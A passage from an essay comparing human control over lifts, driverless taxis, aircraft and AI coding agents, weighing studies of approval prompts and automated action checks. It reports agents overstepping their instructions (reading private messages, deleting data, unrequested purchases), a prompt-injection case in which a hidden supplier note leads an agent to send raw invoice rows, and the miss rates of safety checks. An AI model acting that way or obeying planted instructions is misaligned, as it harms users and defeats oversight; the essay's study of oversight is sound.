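These figures seem to conflict with Stack Overflow's finding that 63% of respondents rarely or never use autopilot. Part of the difference comes from who answered, since only about half of Stack Overflow's respondents used Claude Code. But both findings could be true of the same person. A developer who set a rule in March allowing all Python programs may still see several prompts a day in June, and honestly say that the agent never runs on autopilot. The remaining prompts keep perceived control high,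 even though the old rule lets the agent do nearly anything without asking.

Records from after August 2026 will be harder to interpret, because auto mode is now the default.

People hold on to decisions about the goal for longer than decisions about execution. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic used a model to attribute each decision to the user or the agent, but the gap is large. A user who has stopped reading commands may still care a great deal about the agent's goal.

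### Lifts without operators

Lift passengers gave up human operators decades ago. According to a popular story, push-button lifts were available by about 1900, but people were too frightened to ride without an operator. After New York's lift operators went on strike in 1945, the industry won passengers over with stop buttons, telephones and reassuring advertisements.

Fear may well have slowed the switch to automatic lifts, but it doesn't fully explain the delay. Residents of small apartment buildings were using push-button lifts without an operator early in the twentieth century. In tall office buildings, operators did work that the early automatic systems did badly, such as serving a morning rush with several lifts at once. Automatic controls that could coordinate a group of lifts became common only around the middle of the century. By then, wages and the risk of strikes gave owners good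 reasons to buy them.

Building owners also decided whether to automate the lifts. An office worker on the twentieth floor could only ride the new lift or climb the stairs, so people's use of it is poor evidence that a stop button had reassured them. The technology, the cost of labour and the safety features all changed in the same period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to adoption.

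If the stop button did help people accept automatic lifts, they no longer need it. In many American lifts, the stop switch now requires a key or sits behind a locked panel, and people ride without being able to use it. They can still press an alarm or speak to someone if the lift gets stuck.

### Taxis without drivers

Driverless taxis are a better test because most passengers have an alternative. A Waymo passenger can change the destination, ask the car to pull over and call a support agent, but can't take the wheel. The request to pull over is weaker than a stop control because the car first has to find somewhere safe to stop. In an emergency on a fast road, the car might not stop soon enough to help.

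Many people accept these terms. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was a state record and 50% more than a year earlier. By 1 September, Waymo offered commercial driverless service in 13 American metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*.

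Ridership depends on more than how people feel about control. Waymo had more cars and a larger service area than a year before. Weekly rides in California were about 9% lower in July and August than in June, then rose about 24% in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with a pause of more than two months in Waymo's use of freeways. Passengers had no more control over the car in September than in August, but they could make some trips faster.

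Some people now use the service habitually. In June, Waymo (2026) announced an invitation-only membership for its most frequent riders. For a monthly fee, members get benefits including priority pickups and 10% back on their rides. Waymo probably wouldn't sell faster pickups to people who were still nervous about getting in.

But ridership can't show how many people refuse to ride, or whether riders have stopped wanting control. Comparing the opinions of riders and non-riders wouldn't settle this either, because people who already trusted the technology were more likely to try it. A better test would be to take a group of people who are willing to ride but never have, offer free rides to a random half, then ask everyone in the group the same questions a few months later.

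Passengers also still depend partly on people. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California between July and September, or about 4 times for every 100 rides. Almost half of the miles were driven without a passenger, so if the cars needed help equally often with and without one, staff helped about 2 times per 100 rides while someone was inside. Passengers don't have to notice the problem or ask for help, because other people have the job of oversight, much as pilots do on an airliner.

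### Which controls people give up

Across the three cases, people readily stop approving individual steps, but they still choose the goal and usually want a way to get help or end the activity.

| Form of control | Lift passenger | Waymo passenger | Experienced Claude Code user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Picks a floor | Picks a destination | Makes most planning decisions |
| Approving each step | No | No | Often gives it up |
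| Interrupting | Often can't reach the stop switch | Can ask the car to pull over | Interrupts about 9% of turns |
| Taking over the task | No | No | Can do the work by hand |
| Getting help | Alarm or telephone | Support agent, plus remote staff who help the car | Often has to solve the problem alone |

People give up control over familiar automation largely because it is convenient. Passengers don't want to approve each turn of a taxi's steering wheel, and a developer gains little from an agent that needs an answer every thirty seconds. People are slower to give up approval when an action affects other people and can't be reversed, such as sending an email to a professor. They may never want to hand over some activities, such as emotional support, however well a machine performs.

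A good track record also takes the place of control, because a passenger can rely on millions of other people's journeys, but some records deserve more confidence than others. Lifts have carried people safely for generations. Waymo has to report its collisions in California, and Hubbard calculates that it had 6.0 per million miles between July and September, counting even minor contact. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures.

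Users of an agent often rely mainly on their own experience, which can be a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 actions. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each, so the agent would cause serious harm once every 250 sessions on average. The chance of no serious harm in 100 sessions, or about 4,000 actions, is about 67%. About two out of three users would therefore see a perfect record over those sessions and have good reason to feel that they no longer needed to check the agent's actions.

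Having someone to call can make up for a passenger's lack of control because that person, or a colleague, can do something about the problem. With an AI agent, the user is usually the one who has to deal with it. When Claude Code is unsure, it stops and asks the developer, who may not have looked at its work for an hour. Waymo's staff still oversee a taxi when its passenger stops paying attention, but when a developer stops paying attention, there may be nobody overseeing the agent unless an employer or an automated action check has taken over.

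## Does human approval stop harmful actions?

A developer who answers every approval prompt may still not be overseeing the agent. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published an experiment in which most people approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among ordinary requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a custom-built environment and answered approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation focused on their answers to the prompts.

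Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's automated action check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. If either the tester or the check could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943, just six more than the check alone. Testers would have added very little because they approved the other 110 commands that the check missed.

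The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this decline but not most of the misses, because even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. On these figures, a break would at best bring a tired reviewer back to 17%.

The 13.6% may not hold for developers at work, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose by wrecking a stranger's test project. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how many the check would have blocked in the same sessions, so the comparison leaves out false alarms. Anthropic also makes the product and had a commercial reason to want the check to do better. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap of 75 percentage points to these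 limitations alone, and people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual. The check would still have let 11% of the commands through, as Willison pointed out.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real work, where people had something to lose. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

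In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something at severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate in auto mode was 2.4%, and it was lower than with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The real sessions are weaker evidence than the experiment, even though they involved actual harm. The testers and the check judged the same commands in the experiment, but users in the real sessions chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the work. Users who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand kept their most dangerous work in manual mode, which would produce more serious accidents there even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

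A separate problem is that the share of flagged sessions containing serious harm also depends on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which contain serious harm, and the pipeline flags all of the harmful sessions along with some harmless ones. If it flags 160 manual sessions, 6.3% of them contain serious harm. If it flags 420 auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents attempt more unusual things when nobody is interrupting them, only 2.4% do. The same gap appears even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic could remove this problem by grading a random sample of all sessions, and could remove the other by assigning users to a mode at random.

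### What approvers can see

People do much better in some other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the session took about 11 minutes.

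One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 routine actions and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that went too far. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, the second 53.9% and the third about 40%. The third group did worst mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when the assistant asked.

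Participants in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between the groups. Yet the people who wrote rules let through about 1.4 more of the seven actions than those who reviewed every action. A rule set to "ask" only postpones the decision, although writing it may feel like taking control.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Among people who reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many users would be glad it had. Only 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. An action can exceed the user's instructions without doing harm, so Yan's figures don't strictly measure how often people catch harmful actions.

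Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless because the danger lies in an earlier step. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

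The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description. A second group saw the exact details of the action, and a third also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's work. The fourth group saw the same information as the third, plus a sentence that explained how the facts were connected, such as a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

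| Reviewers | What they saw | Share of requests that were unsafe or unrequested | Share of those they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | Ordinary approval prompts | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | Plain-language descriptions | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers | Short description | Half | 45.0% |
| The same study | Exact details of the action | Half | 56.7% |
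| The same study | Details, instructions and full log | Half | 67.5% |
| The same study | The same facts, with the consequence stated | Half | 75.8% |

More information clearly helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, but the benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, people who saw the consequence stated approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who had to work it out from the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Decisions also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds when the consequence was stated and 16 seconds with the short description. At 100 prompts a day, that is 55 minutes instead of 27. The volunteers also approved fewer of the safe requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

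Catch rates are much higher in the two experiments where people often met bad requests, and this frequency may partly explain the difference. A volunteer who has just seen two unsafe requests has a reason to check the next one closely. After safely approving 200 commands, a developer has learned that approving is nearly always right. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect, but it suggests that 75.8% is optimistic for ordinary work, where harmful requests are rare.

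Reports of actual trouble also point to poor prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on auto-approve, nicknamed "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking. In 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, and even an attentive user couldn't tell what that is from the prompt. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid harmful code inside ordinary-looking tools and found that automated checks that read only the text of a command have the same weakness.

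People may not know when their review has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that the available checks did not detect, or defective in a way that made a check fail. People readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the undetected defects while feeling highly confident. Many had looked for problems, but they ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, or found evidence of it and misread it.

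These people weren't careless, so telling them to concentrate harder might not have helped much. They needed a sign that something was wrong, and approval prompts usually don't provide one, because a dangerous command appears in the same box as the harmless ones.

### Where to ask people

Anthropic's 97% approval rate doesn't measure what share of harmful actions reviewers catch. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions. Software can approve a larger share than people do and still be selective. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the automated check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The check approved 99.1% of the real actions that reached it, but refused 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

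*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. The 97% is therefore not evidence of trust either. Practitioners described giving up on reviewing logs and changes because they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information.

Users reject plans far more often than single actions (39% against 3%), perhaps partly because plans are easier for them to judge. Someone who wanted a small fix can see that an agent is proposing to rewrite the whole payment system. But to judge one of the commands that carry out the plan, they would need to know what it does to the files on that particular machine.

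So a designer who can ask for only a little of the user's attention should probably have the user review the plan, later departures from it, and the few actions that nobody can undo. Something still has to check the steps after the plan is approved. In the invoice example, the plan was fine and the trouble began halfway through.

Asking for approval less often can also improve the answers people give. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and found that safety was highest when the system referred only some actions to the reviewer. The reviewer was simulated, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. The fast filter in auto mode flags about 93% of dangerous actions and fewer than one in ten harmless ones. If a person saw only what the filter flagged and kept the 17% catch rate of a fresh tester, they would stop about 16% of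 dangerous actions. That is still very low, but it is about three times the 5% that a tired tester who saw everything would stop.

An automated check like OpenAI's might leave people with few questions to answer. In an example that Trębacz and colleagues base on the company's internal use, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for the other 720. The automated check approves 713 of them and refuses 7. The agent finds a safer way to continue after 4 of those refusals and asks the user about the remaining 3. A person can consider three questions carefully, but relies on the check to flag the actions that need review.

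### Rejecting a system that is right

An overseer can also cause harm by overruling a system that is correct. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

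The paper's experiment measured errors in both directions. It compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or enemy, received advice, and could then change their answer. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the shapes of wings and tails.

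Cadets showed automation bias, changing their answer to follow wrong AI advice, in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice. Members of the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar.

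Both groups failed to follow correct advice about 45% of the time, but that figure probably exaggerates how often people reject it. The paper counts everyone who kept their first answer after receiving correct advice, apparently including people whose first answer already matched the advice.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

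Whether people do more good than harm by making the final decision depends on how good they are at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

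The average combines opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both, beating the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an approver does.

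In one of the experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. People alone were 81% accurate at identifying birds, and with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, developers should help most when they know something the agent doesn't, such as what they want, and least when they second-guess its technical work. As agents improve, fewer approvals will involve something the developer knows and the agent doesn't.

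There was some reason to think the losses were fading, since the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023 (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). But the same MIT group has since found a loss with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents could have affected the totals. In an exploratory comparison, results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the idea of leaving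 plans to the user and routine commands to software.

These experiments measure average performance, but an agent's overseer is there mainly to catch rare, serious mistakes. So the meta-analyses are a reason to doubt that a human veto improves routine work. Tests with planted dangers are better evidence on whether a veto prevents disasters, and people performed poorly in the largest such test described here.

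### How the check's errors add up

The automated check also makes both kinds of error. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of the harmful actions in a set taken from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones.

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. This proportion is invented because nobody knows the true one. At the March rates, the check blocks 83 of the harmful actions and lets 17 through. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. A reviewer with the testers' catch rate of 13.6% would stop about 14 harmful actions and let 86 through.

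The check therefore blocks about 483 actions, roughly five out of six of them harmless. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, it would block about 8 of them and still block 400 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks would be mistaken. This doesn't make it a bad check, because a mistaken block often requires only a second attempt by a different route. But users who review the blocked actions will find that most were harmless, and they could easily get into the habit of approving those too. Approval fatigue would then return where harmful actions are most concentrated.

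The 17% is also a rough estimate. The check missed about nine of 52 harmful actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed, because Anthropic could include only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

The check did better against the staged commands in August, missing 11%, perhaps partly because those were clearly dangerous, while whether many of the real ones were acceptable depended on what the user had agreed to. In separate tests, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so this isn't the miss rate for everyday use either.

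### When more use means more harm

If a feeling of control leads people to use agents more, the catch rate has to make up for the extra use. A simple formula shows by how much:

Harm = U·a(1 − c) + (1 − U)·h

U is the share of tasks that people give to the agent. The agent attempts something harmful in a proportion a of its tasks, and reviewers stop a share c of those attempts. People cause harm in a proportion h of the tasks they do themselves. The first part of the formula is the harm from the agent, and the second is the harm from people.

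In the forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, about 47% of people chose a model they could not change and about 70% chose one they could adjust. As an illustration rather than an estimate for any real agent, suppose an approval prompt also raises an agent's use from 47% to 70%, and that people never cause harm themselves (h = 0). Let a be the agent's rate of harm without review, and c the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop. Harm is 0.47a without the prompt and 0.70a(1 − c) with it. These are equal when c is about 33%, so reviewers would have to stop about a third of harmful actions to keep total harm from rising.

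Harm would rise by about 29% at the testers' catch rate of 13.6% and fall by about 84% at the check's catch rate of 89%. The prompt could therefore increase harm overall, even though every action it stopped would otherwise have gone ahead.

Reviewers would need to stop a larger share of harmful actions if people who feel in control also hand over riskier work, as the privacy experiments suggest they might. If the agent's harm rate rose by a fifth, reviewers would need to stop about 44%.

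But people also cause harm when they work alone, as when a tired administrator deletes the wrong database. Whenever a(1 − c) is lower than h, an agent with a reviewer is safer than a person doing the same task, and each extra task given to the agent reduces harm. Even if the unsupervised agent is somewhat more dangerous than a person, reviewers need a catch rate lower than 33%, because the agent's work replaces some human mistakes. If people cause harm half as often as an unsupervised agent, reviewers need to stop only about 16% of its harmful actions to keep total harm from rising. If people cause harm about 59% as often, the testers' 13.6% would be enough.

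## Aviation and the division of control between pilot and machine

Airline pilots train for years to supervise one kind of machine, they work in pairs, and their own lives depend on the result. A developer answering approval prompts usually lacks these advantages, so if people keep real control over automation anywhere, we would expect it to be in a cockpit. Flight recorders show what pilots did second by second, which lets investigators compare what a crew seemed to believe with what the aircraft was doing.

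### Limits a pilot can and cannot exceed

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The manufacturer has to decide what the computers should do when a pilot asks for something dangerous.

Airbus chose hard limits for the A320, its first fly-by-wire airliner. In normal operation, the pilot can't tilt the aircraft too steeply, overload its structure or stall it, even by holding the stick fully back. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. Its pilots feel resistance and get warnings as they approach a limit but, according to the magazine Airways, can push past it in an emergency.

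Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) gives two reasons for hard limits. Loss of control has long been a leading cause of accidents, and the limits let pilots get the best performance from the aircraft with less risk of damaging it. For example, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and let the computers find the steepest safe climb. Without the limits, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull, and might pull too gently for fear of stalling.

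Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* quotes Boeing's stated philosophy that the pilot is "the final authority". The limit on structural load, measured in g, or multiples of the aircraft's weight, shows the case for this most clearly. Airbus' computers stop the pilot from exceeding 2.5 g. But regulators require the structure to withstand one and a half times its design limit, or 3.75 g, so an Airbus pilot can't use the last third of the aircraft's strength. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Bubble of Protection* (1999), Ron Rogers, an A320 captain at an American pilots' union, points out that a load above 3.8 g may damage an aircraft, but less than hitting the ground would. The article also cites a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose crew pulled well over 2.5 g to recover from a dive in 1985.

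These arguments concern different emergencies, since a hard limit helps when the pilot would otherwise misjudge the manoeuvre and a soft one when the designers did not foresee the situation. The crew of the 747 might never have entered the dive in an aircraft with hard limits, so their recovery doesn't show which design is safer overall.

Part of the difference is historical. Boeing wanted the 777 to fly like its older, mechanically controlled aircraft, and both companies have mostly kept their first fly-by-wire designs so that pilots can move easily between models. Airlines have bought thousands of aircraft of each kind. Pilots are evidently willing to fly aircraft with some limits they can't exceed, although, like office workers using an automatic lift, they mostly use what someone else has bought.

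However, Airbus's limits depend on sensors. If the computers detect unreliable readings, they turn off some of the protections. The pilot therefore gets more control at the same time as the aircraft becomes harder to understand.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people often do badly when they have to take over from automation. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers who consider people unreliable still leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate, including handling many emergencies.

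An operator who mostly watches gets little practice, and physical skills deteriorate without it. But operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal work. They also need time to work out what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

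Monitoring is difficult too, because even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators do, they can hardly check each decision in real time.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because the work provides so little practice. Some of this training can be done on simulators, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Companies also tend to train operators to follow procedures, even though they employ them mainly to handle events that the procedures don't cover.

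Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. This is only an anecdote, but Bainbridge used it to point out that skill gives operators a sense of control, because they know they could take over if necessary. Without that confidence, their job is very boring but also very responsible.

### Air France 447

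On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes how ice crystals blocked the probes that measured airspeed. The autopilot then disconnected, and the computers switched to a set of rules without protection against stalling.

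One co-pilot said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The BEA judged these instructions imprecise but sufficient to deal with the immediate problem. The co-pilot at the controls lowered the nose, but not enough.

All the airspeed displays were correct again within about a minute. By then the aircraft was close to stalling, and an alarm repeated the word "stall" for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned the alarm. The pilot flying needed to push the nose down to recover, but he applied full power and kept pulling the nose up.

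The alarm then became misleading. To prevent false alarms, its designers had made it ignore the angle of attack whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. The aircraft was now in such a deep stall that the measured airspeed fell below that threshold, and the alarm stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the alarm started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected but didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

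The pilot's beliefs about his control were wrong in two ways. BEA suggests that he may have shared "the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall". This was true under the normal rules, and probably on every other flight he had made in an A330, but it stopped being true when the autopilot disconnected. Later he said he had no control of the aircraft at all, although the control surfaces were still moving as he directed. In the first minute he had the power to prevent the accident but didn't understand what he had to do. BEA doubts that a crew could have recovered from the full stall that followed unless they were exceptionally determined.

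Bainbridge's account explains much of this, but not all. The pilots took over in difficult conditions with little time to understand them, as Bainbridge would have expected. But they had been watching the automation, since they noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected. Loss of skill can't be the main explanation either, because the co-pilots had never trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, and they had practised stalls lower down, in exercises where they expected the alarm. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The autopilot did, but the crew received no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings.

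Other crews had made similar mistakes. BEA studied earlier flights that lost their airspeed readings in cruise and found that the crews often doubted the stall alarm and did not follow the official procedure. Those flights ended safely because the crews had stayed close to their original flight path. According to Airbus' *Safety beyond standard* (2023), the company has improved the design since 2020 by adding more alerts and protections that keep working when the normal rules no longer apply.

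A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash in 2023, but an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026 and held them solely culpable, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. Under that ruling, the pilots were not the crumple zone in Elish's sense. But the court fined each company only €225,000, and Air France planned to appeal, according to Statement's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026).

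### Which flying skills fade

A simulator experiment published in 2014 tested which skills pilots retain after years of flying with automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours' experience, flew with different amounts of automation switched off. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the main aids off.

The 16 pilots could still handle the aircraft well. Flying the approach to the airport by hand and from basic instruments, none strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, and only three drifted significantly off the path to the runway. They did worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

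The experimenters also gave the pilots the fault that had started the Air France accident, a loss of reliable airspeed readings. All 16 noticed that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times. Still, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, as the Air France pilot needed to do, and 15 eventually identified the problem.

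Pilots' attention may matter as much as their practice. When the experimenters asked what they were thinking about, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% when flying by hand from basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered more also set off more stall warnings. The group was small, and less able pilots might daydream more, so this doesn't prove that daydreaming weakens skill. The experimenters also had no record of the pilots' earlier performance, so they couldn't measure the decline directly.

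The results partly support Bainbridge, who expected both physical and mental skills to decline, but the physical skills lasted better. Occasional hand-flying is therefore a poor remedy on its own, because pilots can keep their manual skills while losing the habit of working out where they are and what has failed.

### The 737 MAX

The Air France crew knew that the automation had disconnected. But when a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, its pilots had been struggling with software that their manual didn't describe.

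The MAX's engines were larger than those on older 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessor. If a sensor showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The similar handling also had commercial value, because airlines could move pilots to the MAX without simulator training.

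MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but about five seconds later MCAS could push again. On older 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from moving against the pilot, but MCAS bypassed that safeguard on the MAX.

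Pilots could shut MCAS off with two switches between the seats that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. A different Lion Air crew used them the day before the crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault, and landed safely. The captain of the flight that crashed countered MCAS more than 20 times but never used the switches. He then handed over to the first officer, who couldn't stop the dive, and all 189 people on board died. Neither crew had any indication in the cockpit that they needed to use the switches.

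About a week later, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure for using the switches, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the instructions mandatory. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast, with its engines still near take-off thrust, that they couldn't turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored power to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

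Boeing had told the FAA that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure as a familiar problem and respond within seconds. American accident investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Congressional investigators found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. The FAA had therefore accepted MCAS partly because it assumed that pilots could regain control in time, which ordinary crews could not reliably do. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the system.

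Before investigators had established the causes, researchers writing in Undark (2019) warned that pilots of highly automated aircraft can lose track of what is happening. That warning fits Air France 447 better than Lion Air. The Lion Air pilots could not have formed an accurate picture of a program they had never heard of, however closely they paid attention.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. The FAA let it return to service in November 2020, but only with changes to the software and pilot training.

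| | At the time of the crashes | After the FAA's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS relied on one | MCAS compares two and stays off if they disagree |
| Repeated activation | Could keep pushing the nose down | Acts once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
| Strength | Could overpower a pilot pulling on the column | The pilot can always counter it with the column |
| What pilots learn | A short computer course that left out MCAS | A full description and simulator training |

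Three of these changes reduced how much the pilots had to do. The Ethiopian crew had known about the switches and still crashed, so it might not have been enough for the FAA to require only a clearer manual and more practice with them.

### A system that takes over at the last moment

The US Air Force has also put software in its F-16 fighters that moves the controls without the pilot's approval, and pilots have received it much better. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) prevents pilots from flying into the ground when they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The Air Force introduced it in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

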